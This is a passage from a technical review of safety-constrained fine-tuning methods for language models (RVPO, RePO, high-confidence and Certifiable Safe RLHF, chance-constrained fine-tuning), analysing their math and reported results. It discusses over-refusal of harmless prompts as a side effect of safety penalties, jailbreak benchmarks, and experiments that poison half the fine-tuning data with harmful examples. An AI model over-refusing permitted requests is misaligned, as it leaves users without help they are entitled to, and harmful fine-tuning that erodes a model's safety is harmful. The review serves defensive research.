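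These environments provide little evidence about which measure gives the best protection. The noise in LunarLander and the two robot tasks is symmetric, so avoiding it reduces both the upside and the downside. Two-sided and one-sided measures therefore favor the same behavior, and the comparison mostly tests how easy each measure is to optimize. The tasks also don't involve language, and none of the nine measures uses a fixed target.

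Variance penalties can work with a different estimator. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, point out that earlier methods usually train a second critic to estimate the variance of the return, because the variance has no simple recursion either. They replaced that critic with statistics on how much the main critic's estimates fluctuate during learning. The variance of the return fell by up to 83% in simulated navigation, and its standard deviation fell by 63% in a case study on manufacturing superconductors.

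They also cap the penalty, and their convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay bounded, even if it doesn't match the true variance. The proof is therefore little evidence about whether the policy minimizes the variance of the return. Consistency is a natural goal in manufacturing, where a part can deviate from its specification in either direction, but with harmful responses only deviations toward more harm are bad.

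### A variance penalty within one response

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026), a paper from Apple, describes a variance penalty for language model training in which each response receives several rewards, such as one for accuracy and one for format. The penalty applies to the variance across those rewards for a single response, so it does not measure how much harm varies from one response to another.

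The paper starts from an existing method called GDPO. For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses. GDPO standardizes each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then averages each response's standardized rewards. A high score on one reward can therefore make up for a failure on another, which the paper calls constraint neglect. Constraint neglect resembles safety compensation, but the offsetting happens within one response. In 7B (7-billion-parameter) models trained with GDPO, scores on a medical benchmark averaged 43.1% for communication quality and 12.3% for completeness.

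RVPO replaces the average with a soft minimum. If a response has standardized rewards $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$, its score is

$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M e^{-kZ_j}\Big).$$

When $k$ is close to zero, this is the average, and as $k$ grows it approaches the lowest reward. In between, each reward has an influence proportional to $e^{-kZ_j}$, so the low ones count for most. If the rewards lie close together, a Taylor expansion gives

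$$A \approx \mu_Z - \frac{k}{2}\,\sigma_Z^2,$$

where $\mu_Z$ and $\sigma_Z^2$ are the mean and variance of the response's own rewards. The researchers also tested an explicit variance penalty, $\mu_Z-\beta\sigma_Z^2$, which matches the approximation when $\beta=k/2$.

The two versions differ once the rewards are far apart. The table compares them for four responses with three rewards each.

| Standardized rewards | Average | Explicit penalty, $\beta=1$ | SoftMin, $k=2$ |
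|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −2 | 0 | −2 | −1.45 |
| 2, −1, −1 | 0 | −2 | −0.80 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The first three responses have the same average. The explicit penalty treats one bad failure among good scores the same as one success among mediocre ones, because their variances are equal, while SoftMin penalizes the bad failure more. The last row shows a worse defect in the explicit penalty, where raising one reward from 0 to 3 and leaving the others unchanged lowers the score from 0 to −1. SoftMin never falls when a reward improves, so it is closer to a downside measure.

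The method still has no fixed target, because it standardizes every reward within the group. If all the responses to a prompt fail a safety criterion, a fixed target would penalize every one, but this method gives each a standardized reward of zero for that criterion, the same as if all had passed.

### What happened on HealthBench

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 medical prompts. Each prompt came with 5 to 17 criteria, and another language model judged whether a response met each one. They evaluated the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with detailed scoring rules. The table gives averages over five training seeds, first for the best checkpoint of each run and then for the final one.

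| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GDPO (average of the rewards) | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| RVPO with SoftMin | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |
| RVPO with explicit variance, $\beta=1$ | 0.172 / 0.023 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.222 / 0.153 |
| Lowest reward only | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.243 / 0.157 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.143 |

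At 14B, SoftMin reached 0.254 against 0.207 for GDPO, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.017 and 0.032. But GDPO was a weak baseline at that size, since two simpler methods also beat it. Asking the judge for a single overall score gave 0.242, and using only the lowest reward gave 0.243. SoftMin's lead of about 0.01 over these methods is smaller than the variation between seeds. Its advantage over GDPO is clearer at the end of training, when GDPO's scores had collapsed at 7B and 14B. The first figure in each pair is inflated for every method because the researchers picked the best checkpoint by its HealthBench score.

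The explicit variance penalty performed inconsistently. It matched SoftMin at 7B, where the researchers had tuned it, but at 3B its final score was far below that of the plain average. They also trained the 7B model with a range of constant values of $\beta$, and performance neither rose nor fell steadily as $\beta$ increased, which they interpret as sensitivity to the coefficient. But they ran each value only once, and the final score with $\beta=1$ had a standard deviation of 0.035 across seeds, so chance may explain part of the pattern. SoftMin's coefficient was also hard to set. Raising $k$ gradually from 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 0.204 in a single run, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave zero.

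Focusing on the lowest reward also gives more influence to an unreliable judge. When the researchers flipped the verdicts on one criterion at random half the time, that criterion received 2.1 times an equal share of influence under the hard minimum and 1.2 times under SoftMin. They detected no effect on HealthBench scores.

A second experiment trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Models trained with either version of RVPO learned the format faster, but all the methods reached similar final accuracy. Neither experiment trained against a score for harm. If a developer made safety one of the rewards, RVPO would stop other qualities from fully offsetting an unsafe answer. But it would not distinguish a model that is often slightly unsafe from one that is rarely but severely unsafe.

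### The spread of harm across responses

No published study appears to train a language model against the variance of harm across its responses as a measure of risk in its own right. Chittepu and colleagues come closest with their high-confidence version of Safe RLHF. During training they require

$$\hat m + K\hat s \le \tau,$$

where $\hat m$ and $\hat s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost in a sample of responses and $\tau$ is the limit. Their aim is to be confident about the mean. A sample average could look safe by luck, so they add a margin for sampling error, and then test the finished model on prompts that they held back. If an upper confidence bound on its mean cost exceeds the limit, the procedure returns no model.

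The factor $K$ shrinks as the samples grow, so with unlimited data only the mean would matter. With realistic samples, the standard deviation can matter a great deal. The researchers set

$$K = \frac{4\,t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + \frac{2\,t_n}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $B$ is the number of responses in a training batch, $n$ is the number of held-back prompts, and $t_B$ and $t_n$ are quantiles of Student's t-distribution. For 90% confidence, a batch of 30 and 4,000 held-back prompts, $K$ is about 1.

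With $K=1$, the training constraint can rank a harmless model last. In the earlier comparison, model A gave mildly harmful responses 10% of the time, model B gave severely harmful ones 2% of the time, and model C gave none. The left side of the constraint is −2.0 for model A, −2.1 for model B and −1.0 for model C, because model C's responses range from barely safe to very safe. The same effect appears in the gradient, where the weight on a response is, apart from a constant, $C+K(C-m)^2/(2s)$, with $m$ and $s$ the true mean and standard deviation. This weight is lowest at $C=m-s/K$, so when $K=1$, training favors responses one standard deviation below the mean over even safer ones.

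The method did well against ordinary Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each method, using the same reward and cost models, and used GPT-4 to compare the responses to 100 new prompts. For harmlessness, GPT-4 rated the high-confidence model better on 46 prompts and the Safe RLHF model better on 29, with 25 ties. For helpfulness, the counts were 55, 30 and 15. In a separate test on a smaller model, all 30 training runs met the limit on mean cost.

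They also trained the Llama model once with each method at each of five limits, from 0 down to −12. Both methods met the three looser limits, but only the high-confidence method met the limits of −9 and −12.

None of these results shows that reducing the spread of harm made the models safer. Adding $K\hat s$ to the constraint also forces the mean cost further below the limit, and a stricter limit on the mean might have produced the same gains. Separating the two effects would require training a model with Safe RLHF to the same mean cost as the high-confidence method, then comparing how often, and how severely, each model's responses were harmful.

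## Rectified Policy Optimization: penalizing only the excess over the safety limit

A limit on average cost allows safety compensation, in which safe responses offset unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues give the example of two responses with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe. The average would still meet the limit if that response's cost doubled. The first version of the paper called this effect safety interference. It can make some responses more cautious than necessary while leaving others unsafe.

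The paper gives an example from a model trained with Safe RLHF. When a user asked for good reasons to kill a person, the model refused and explained why. When a user asked it to promote a YouTube prank that involved snatching a police officer's gun, it did not warn that the prank might be harmful or illegal. An average-cost limit permits this pattern because safe responses can offset unsafe ones, although two responses are not enough to show that this happened here.

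Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces each cost with its positive part, $\max(C,0)$. In the example, the two costs become 0 and 5, and their average is 2.5. Making the safe response safer no longer changes the average.

### From a ban on harmful responses to a partial moment

RePO starts from the strict requirement that every response the policy can give has a cost of at most zero. Numbers that are never negative average zero only if all of them are zero, so the requirement is equivalent to

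$$\mathbb{E}[\max(C(x,y),0)] = 0.$$

The left side is the lower partial moment of order one with target zero, though Peng and colleagues do not use the finance term. They then prove that the strict problem is equivalent to

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; -\mathbb{E}[R] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)].$$

If a policy gives harmful responses with positive probability, the objective grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases, so the inner maximum is infinite. The solution to the outer minimization must therefore be a policy that gives no harmful responses.

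This resembles the Lagrangian in Safe RLHF, but the usual duality argument does not apply. That argument guarantees a finite optimal multiplier if some policy keeps the constrained cost strictly below its limit, which is known as Slater's condition. Although a policy's average cost can fall below its limit, its average rectified cost cannot fall below its limit of zero, so no policy meets the condition.

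Suppose a prompt has one safe response and one harmful response with a cost of 5. Both have the same reward and the same probability under the reference model. The best policy gives the harmful response 0.67% of the time when $\lambda/\beta=1$ and 0.0045% of the time when $\lambda/\beta=2$. No finite multiplier reduces this probability to zero, so the best multiplier is infinite.

For the same reason, the multiplier $\lambda$ in RePO never falls. Each update adds the average rectified cost, times a step size. Peng and colleagues describe the result as a running total of past violations. They cap $\lambda$ at $\lambda_{\max}$ because a very large multiplier could make the model overly conservative and less helpful. Once $\lambda$ reaches the cap, the objective is reward minus a fixed multiple of the rectified cost. This is Fishburn's model adapted to fine-tuning, with order one, target zero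 and weight $k=\lambda_{\max}$.

### How the algorithm works

RePO uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. The algorithm splits the batch into safe responses, with $C\le 0$, and unsafe ones.
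3. On the safe responses, it updates the policy toward higher reward and ignores the cost.
4. On the unsafe responses, it updates the policy toward higher reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and divides this part of the update by $1+\lambda$.
5. It raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch's average rectified cost, up to the cap.

For Alpaca-7B, $\lambda$ started at 1 and was capped at 15, with a step size of 0.1. If the rectified cost averaged 5 in every batch, $\lambda$ would reach the cap after 28 batches.

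The division in step 4 changes what a large multiplier does. The table shows the weight on each part of the update.

| $\lambda$ | Reward, safe responses | Reward, unsafe responses | Cost, unsafe responses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The update never gives the cost of an unsafe response more weight than the reward on a safe one, although the stated objective gives it 15 times the weight when $\lambda$ is 15. Raising $\lambda$ from 15 to 80 therefore does little more to discourage harm. Safe RLHF also divides by $1+\lambda$, but it divides the whole update, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

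### Why the update is not the exact gradient

The exact policy gradient of the average rectified cost weights each response by $\max(C,0)$. PPO instead uses an advantage, roughly the response's cost minus the cost a critic network predicted. The sign of an advantage doesn't indicate whether a response is safe, so Peng and colleagues could not rectify the advantage directly. They used the costs to identify unsafe responses and applied the cost advantage only to those, which they describe as an approximation.

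In an ordinary policy gradient, the subtracted prediction cancels out on average. RePO leaves the safe responses out of the cost term, so the prediction still has an effect. Let $b$ be the predicted cost for a prompt. Leaving aside PPO's clipping and the fact that the critic revises its prediction at each token, the expected cost term is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[C>0]\,(C-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)] \;-\; b\,\nabla_\theta P(C>0).$$

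The update thus mixes the partial moment of order one with the shortfall probability, the quantity in Roy's rule. When the policy usually answers a prompt safely, $b$ is negative and the second term adds the same penalty to every response with a cost above zero. With $b=-10$, a response with cost 0.1 has a weight of 10.1 and one with cost 8 has a weight of 18. The exact rectified cost would weight the second response 80 times as heavily as the first. On prompts that the policy has mostly learned to answer safely, RePO's penalty therefore depends much less on severity than its formula implies.

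When the policy usually answers a prompt harmfully, $b$ is positive and the second term works against safety. Suppose three equally likely responses have costs of −1, 2 and 20, so an accurate critic predicts 7. A negative number in the last two columns means the cost term makes the response more likely.

| Cost | Exact weight | RePO weight | Exact, minus average | RePO, minus average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
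| −1 | 0 | 0 | −7.3 | −2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | −5 | −5.3 | −7.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 13 | 12.7 | 10.3 |

Both updates make the most harmful response less likely. The exact gradient moves most of the probability to the safe response, while RePO's cost term moves most of it to the mildly harmful one. Training a separate critic on $\max(C,0)$ and applying its advantage to every response would remove this difference.

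### Results on Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with the prompts, reward model and cost model that the Safe RLHF team had released. They compared the resulting model with two released models, Beaver-v1.0 from the first round of Safe RLHF and a model trained with SACPO. SACPO trains directly on preference data, first for helpfulness and then for safety, and also limits the average cost.

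The cost model scored 96.08% of RePO's responses at zero or below, compared with 90.58% for Safe RLHF, 80.72% for SACPO and 43.99% for Alpaca-7B before this training. The average helpfulness score rose by 1.01 with RePO and fell by 0.71 with Safe RLHF. In the first version of the paper, it fell by 0.04 with SACPO.

RePO was trained against the same cost model used to evaluate it here, so the researchers also had GPT-4o score the safety of each response from 0 to 10, and counted scores above 5 as safe. They used 518 prompts, 100 from the Safe RLHF test set and the rest from four other collections. They also repeated the comparison with Llama 3.2-3B, this time training the models for all three methods themselves. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, and the last row is the average across collections, weighted by number of prompts.

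| Prompts | Alpaca: Safe RLHF | Alpaca: SACPO | Alpaca: RePO | Llama: Safe RLHF | Llama: SACPO | Llama: RePO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe RLHF test set (100) | 81.0 | 69.0 | 94.0 | 73.0 | 35.0 | 86.0 |
| Physical safety (100) | 22.0 | 33.0 | 49.0 | 24.0 | 11.0 | 49.0 |
| Hateful speech (178) | 42.7 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.9 | 68.0 |
| Controversial topics (40) | 50.0 | 80.5 | 67.5 | 42.5 | 47.4 | 70.0 |
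| Malicious instructions (100) | 66.3 | 61.2 | 84.7 | 50.0 | 18.6 | 71.4 |
| All prompts | 51.16 | 59.50 | 72.03 | 46 | 25 | 69 |

RePO did best in every row except controversial topics with Alpaca, where SACPO was ahead. It kept its advantage on prompts unlike its training prompts, but it still gave unsafe answers to about half of the physical-safety prompts, which ask the model to justify something dangerous, such as holding soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque. The wider range of prompts explains much of the gap between the 96.08% from the cost model and the 72.03% from GPT-4o, and scoring error may explain some of the rest.

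The researchers also had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses on harmlessness, helpfulness and detail, with priority to harmlessness. On the Safe RLHF test set, RePO beat Safe RLHF by 63% to 18% with Alpaca, but with Llama, each method won 42%. RePO's Llama model gave safe answers more often than Safe RLHF's on those prompts, so GPT-4o may have preferred other qualities of the Safe RLHF answers. With only 100 prompts, chance could also explain part of the difference.

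### Did the rectified cost cause the improvement?

The clearest evidence of safety compensation comes from the training logs. Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with RePO and Safe RLHF on three sets of prompts, chosen so that the starting model's average cost was above, near or below zero. They ran each method with five random seeds. In the last steps, only a few of the 128 responses in each batch were unsafe under RePO, compared with about a third under Safe RLHF. The first version of the paper reports that the number of unsafe responses can even rise during Safe RLHF training, because training shifts toward helpfulness once the model's average cost meets the limit.

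These runs show that a policy can satisfy an average-cost limit of zero and still be unsafe much of the time, but they do not show that rectifying the cost works better than choosing a stricter limit. Dai and colleagues lowered the limit to −3 after their first round, and the comparison on Alpaca uses only their first-round model.

RePO also did better than Safe RLHF on average cost, scoring 1.35 points lower on the Safe RLHF test set. Part of the reason may be the multiplier, which can fall in Safe RLHF once the average cost meets the limit, but in RePO can only rise or stay at its cap. A plain cost with a multiplier that never fell would also have produced safer responses.

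The Llama runs also differed in learning rate and reward scaling. RePO's learning rate for the policy was $7.5\times10^{-6}$, two and a half times Safe RLHF's $3\times10^{-6}$. RePO also multiplied the reward by 0.05, and the paper lists no such scaling for Safe RLHF. If Safe RLHF used the unscaled reward, then at the same cost multiplier, RePO's objective weighted cost relative to reward 20 times as heavily as Safe RLHF's did. SACPO may have been a weak baseline on Llama, because the researchers reused settings from the original SACPO paper and SACPO's safe share was only about three percentage points above the starting model's.

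Peng and colleagues revised the paper in February 2025, adding the Llama experiments and raising the reported share of SACPO responses that the cost model rated safe from 75.85% to 80.72%. The revision has no ablation that holds penalty strength equal. Such a test would tighten the average-cost limit until both methods reached the same average reward, then compare how many responses were harmful and how harmful they were. The NeurIPS version appeared later in 2025.

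### A fixed penalty on the average

Certifiable Safe RLHF (Pandit and colleagues) also uses a rectified penalty, with a fixed weight. But it rectifies the batch average instead of each response's cost, so its penalty is not a partial moment. Once the average exceeds the limit, the update uses the unrectified cost of every response, so making an already safe response safer also reduces the penalty.

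The researchers trained a new cost model on 2,500 labelled examples. It gives each response a score from 0 to 1, which is the estimated probability that the response is harmful. They set the penalty weight to 20 and list limits of −0.4 and −0.5. The average of such scores cannot be negative, so these are presumably limits of 0.4 and 0.5 written with the sign convention of Safe RLHF.

Safety compensation remains possible under this penalty. If four of ten responses score 0.95 and six score 0.02, the average is 0.392, which is under a limit of 0.4, so the penalty does not apply, even though four responses are harmful. The bounded scale restricts the compensation because no response can score below 0. With unbounded scores, a single response at −60 could offset twelve at +5.

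Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if the weight is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The proof assumes that a policy meeting the limit can earn an average reward of at least zero. Without that assumption, the weight must be twice as large. With a weight of 20 and rewards of up to 10, even the more favourable version allows an average of 0.9 when the limit is 0.4. The researchers chose the weight by experiment rather than from $R_{\max}$, so the theorem gives little assurance about the models they trained.

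Their experiments separate the effects of the new cost model and the new penalty. Human evaluators judged responses to prompts from the researchers' own collection and to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test of attempts to bypass a model's safety training.

| Cost model | Training penalty | Own prompts: safe | Own prompts: safe and helpful | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful |
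|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, rectified average | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed, rectified average | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty raised the safe share by 6.3 points on the first set and 10.5 on the second with the Safe RLHF cost model, and by 18.3 and 20.5 points with the new cost model. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, gave a similar pattern on JailbreakBench. Whenever the fixed penalty applies to the harmful responses in a batch, it also counts the safe ones, so these gains are not evidence for a downside-only measure. They fit a simpler explanation, that a large weight applied at full strength as soon as it switches on reduces harm more than a multiplier that adjusts gradually.

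Pandit and colleagues do rectify each response when they choose among finished answers. From several candidates, they select the one with the highest $R-\lambda\max(C-d,0)$, where $d$ is the limit, so a response gets no bonus for scoring further below the limit. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the new model's selected responses safe, compared with 49 of Safe RLHF's. Both models used the same selection rule, so the comparison doesn't test whether rectifying that rule helped.

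### Over-refusal

In principle, a rectified penalty should cause less over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) than a penalty on the plain cost, because training then compares harmless answers and refusals on reward alone. This depends on the cost model scoring the harmless answers below zero. With RePO's settings for Alpaca, the penalty at the cap is so strong that the best policy would almost never give an answer scored at +1. If the cost model wrongly scores harmless medical answers at +1, training will push the policy toward refusing medical questions.

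Peng and colleagues tested RePO on harmful and sensitive requests and did not measure over-refusal. The rise in its average helpfulness score does not rule out over-refusal, because a refusal can also score well. When a user asked for a baseball player's home address, the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca refused in 14 words. The RePO version refused in more than 150, including advice on protecting personal data, a thank-you and a disclaimer. Reward-only updates on safe responses could encourage such elaborate refusals, but one example does not show how common they are.

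Pandit and colleagues tested their model on XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Human evaluators judged that it responded correctly to 225 of the harmless prompts and 191 of the harmful ones, compared with 221 and 179 for Safe RLHF. It was therefore safer without refusing more harmless prompts. However, it combined the new cost model with the new penalty, so the result doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. When they raised the penalty's weight from 20 to 30, the cost model rated every response safe, but many responses lost much of their helpfulness score.

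In supervised fine-tuning, developers can also set a separate requirement for each training example. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) compared these pointwise constraints with average constraints and a fixed penalty on Llama 2-7B. The fixed penalty had the same weight for safe and unsafe prompts, and it discouraged refusals of safe prompts too strongly while encouraging refusals of unsafe prompts too weakly. Average constraints made refusals of unsafe prompts more likely, but with more variation between prompts. The pointwise method reached a refusal rate of 99.8% and a harmlessness rate of 96.6%. On a general instruction-following test, its answers won 45.0% of comparisons with the base model, so the method made the model somewhat less helpful.

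## Chance-constrained fine-tuning: limiting the share of degraded answers

A chance constraint is looser than a pointwise one because it lets a fixed share of the examples miss the requirement. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) apply a chance constraint to a common problem, in which a safe model starts to answer harmful requests after a developer fine-tunes it on a new task. This can happen even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

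Their method needs a second dataset of prompts paired with safe responses. For prompt $x_i$ and safe response $y_i$, they measure the degradation

$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_0(y_i\mid x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model, meaning the model as it was before training on the task. A degradation of 0.1 means that the safe response has become about 10% less probable. A negative value means that it has become more probable. The chance constraint is

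$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[\Delta_i>\tau] \le \alpha.$$

The chance constraint limits the shortfall probability, which is the probability that a safe response degrades by more than the target $\tau$, to at most $\alpha$. The main experiments use $\tau=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, so at most 5% of the safe responses may lose more than about a tenth of their probability.

### Why a limit on the average permits frequent violations

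Entesari and Fazlyab prove that limiting the average degradation is not equivalent to limiting the share of examples that degrade by more than a threshold $\tau$. If a share $\alpha$ of the examples degrade by $\tau+\eta$, just over the threshold, and the rest do not degrade, the average is $\alpha(\tau+\eta)$. This average meets a limit of $\mu$ for a small enough $\eta$ whenever $\alpha\tau<\mu$. For example, with $\mu=0.05$ and $\tau=0.1$, 40% of the examples can degrade by 0.12, because the average is only 0.048.

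No example in this proof has a negative degradation, so the result does not depend on safety compensation. Compensation makes the problem worse, because if 60% of the safe responses improved by 1, the other 40% could each degrade by 1.6 and the average degradation would still be 0.04.

The proof applies only when $\alpha\tau<\mu$. If degradations are never negative, the share above $\tau$ is at most $\mu/\tau$ by Markov's inequality, so an average of at most $\alpha\tau$ (0.005 with the settings above) would guarantee the chance constraint. The proof therefore counts against loose limits on the average, but not against a strict limit on the average of the positive parts.

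### Replacing the count with a ramp

The policy-gradient identity works for penalties with jumps because the policy generates the responses that the penalty scores. Changing the parameters changes how often each response appears, so the probability of a bad outcome changes smoothly. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, give an explicit gradient of this kind for the probability that an agent stays within a safe set of states throughout an episode.

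Entesari and Fazlyab score fixed texts instead. Each safety example has a fixed weight of $1/n$, so the parameters affect only $\Delta_i$. A small change in the parameters usually leaves every $\Delta_i$ on the same side of $\tau$, so the number of violations does not change. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent cannot use it to reduce violations.

They therefore replace the indicator with a function that is at least as large everywhere, so if its average is at most $\alpha$, the share of violations is too. In the experiments they use the ramp $\max(1+\beta(\Delta-\tau),\,0)$, with slope $\beta$. They also discuss the exponential $e^{\beta(\Delta-\tau)}$, which turns the constraint into a limit on a measure called entropic risk. The table compares the functions for $\tau=0.1$ and $\beta=10$.

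| Degradation | Indicator | Ramp | Exponential |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8,103 |

With these settings the exponential would reject even the reference model, which scores 0.37 on every example against a limit of 0.05.

### The ramp is a partial moment

The ramp starts to rise at $t=\tau-1/\beta$, and moving the slope outside the maximum gives

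$$\max(1+\beta(\Delta-\tau),\,0) = \beta\,\max(\Delta-t,\,0).$$

Requiring the average ramp to be at most $\alpha$ is thus the same as requiring

$$\mathbb E[\max(\Delta-t,0)] \le \alpha/\beta.$$

The left side is a partial moment of order one with target $t$. For $\tau=0.1$, $\beta=10$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the target is zero and the limit is 0.005. Entesari and Fazlyab do not identify their constraint as a partial moment, but this follows arithmetically from the settings they report.

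The main experiments therefore limit the average positive degradation to the level that Markov's inequality requires. This limit is much stricter than the chance constraint it replaces. If every safe response degraded by 0.05, none would cross the threshold of 0.1, but the average would be ten times the limit. If 4% of the responses degraded by 1 and the rest stayed the same, the share of violations would be acceptable, but the average would be 0.04, eight times the limit. Like the mean rectified cost, this average depends on how severe each degradation is, and safe responses that become more probable do not offset those that degrade.

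The severity of a degradation affects the value of the constraint but not the weights in its gradient. When a policy samples its own responses, the weight on each one is the penalty itself. With fixed texts, the weight is the derivative of the penalty, which for this ramp is 10 for every example with a positive degradation and 0 for every other. A safe response that has degraded by 0.01 therefore gets the same weight as one that has degraded by 5. With these settings, the correction includes every example that has degraded at all, although Entesari and Fazlyab describe it as emphasizing examples near or above the threshold. A second-order partial moment would give weights that grow with the degradation.

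### The best slope gives a CVaR constraint

The ramp comes from operations research. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) considers every convex function $\psi(z)$ that is never negative, never decreases, equals 1 at zero and exceeds 1 above it. A convex function lies on or above its tangent at zero, the line $1+az$, so $\psi(z)$ is never below the ramp $\max(1+az,0)$. For each function in the class, there is therefore a ramp that is at least as tight.

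The slope still has to be chosen. If every safe response degrades by 0.05, a ramp with slope 10 rejects the model. A ramp with slope 20 starts at 0.05, gives every example a score of zero and accepts it. Suppose the developer may use whichever slope is most favourable. Writing $\nu$ for the point where the ramp starts, so that $1/\beta=\tau-\nu$, the constraint becomes

$$\mathbb E[\max(\Delta-\nu,0)] \le \alpha(\tau-\nu),
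\qquad\text{or}\qquad
\nu+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb E[\max(\Delta-\nu,0)]\le\tau.$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev minimize the left side of the last inequality over $\nu$ to obtain CVaR. Apart from borderline cases, a slope that satisfies the constraint exists if and only if $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\Delta)\le\tau$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\tau=0.1$, the average degradation among the worst 5% of examples must be at most 0.1. The main experiments fix $\nu$ at zero, which enforces a stricter condition than this CVaR bound.

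Even the CVaR version is conservative. Stanford University's *Chance constrained optimization*, a set of lecture slides, includes a small linear problem whose constraints must hold with probability 90%. The CVaR solution satisfied them in 96% of 10,000 fresh samples, so it was safer than required and its objective value was worse than necessary.

Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, warns that CVaR is often hard to compute unless the uncertain quantity has a moderate number of possible values with known probabilities. A dataset of a few thousand safety examples meets this condition. Here too, training is not guaranteed to find a global optimum, because a language model's loss is not convex in its parameters, but the ramp is still an upper bound on the share of violations.

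Without convexity, there is also less reason to require a convex surrogate. Capping the ramp at 1 would approximate the count more closely, but the capped function would be flat above $\tau$, so training would not improve the examples that had degraded most.

### Correcting the update only when it would break the limit

Let $g(\theta)$ be the average ramp minus $\alpha$, so the model meets the constraint when $g\le0$. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters in the direction $v$ that lowers the task loss fastest. Entesari and Fazlyab choose the direction $d$ closest to $v$ that satisfies

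$$\nabla g\cdot d \le -\kappa g,$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. They borrow this condition from control theory, where engineers use it to keep a system within a safe region. If $v$ already satisfies it, the update is ordinary fine-tuning. Otherwise the update is

$$d = v-\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\nabla g\cdot v+\kappa g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

In a two-parameter model with $v=(3,1)$, $\nabla g=(1,0)$ and $\kappa g=-1$, the task update would raise $g$ at a rate of 3, but the condition allows a rate of at most 1. The formula gives $\lambda=2$ and $d=(1,1)$, so the update is slower in the direction that harms safety and unchanged in the other. The formula sets $\lambda$ at every step, so $\lambda$ does not lag after a violation as the multiplier in Safe RLHF does.

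The experiments set $\kappa$ to the inverse of the learning rate. The change in $g$ over one step is then at most about $-g$, so to a first approximation the constraint must hold after every step. One step can therefore use up all the slack, and if the model has exceeded the limit, the next step must bring it back.

The guarantee assumes exact values of $g$ and its gradient, and small steps in the direction $d$. In the experiments, each step estimates both values from ten safety examples. One example that has degraded by 0.06 is enough to put its batch over the limit, while a batch that misses the degraded examples triggers no correction. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to the estimate of $g$, but list no value for it. They also list AdamW as the optimizer for every method, and because AdamW rescales each coordinate of an update, the actual step may not satisfy the condition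 on $d$.

### Results with half the training data poisoned

The experiments used three open models: Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 5,000 prompts with responses labelled safe, taken from the public BeaverTails dataset. They used the resulting model as the reference and the same 5,000 pairs as the safety examples in the constraint. They then trained each model further for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, half from a harmless task and half harmful prompts with harmful responses. The harmless tasks were SST-2 (judging whether a text is positive or negative), AG News (sorting news by topic) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

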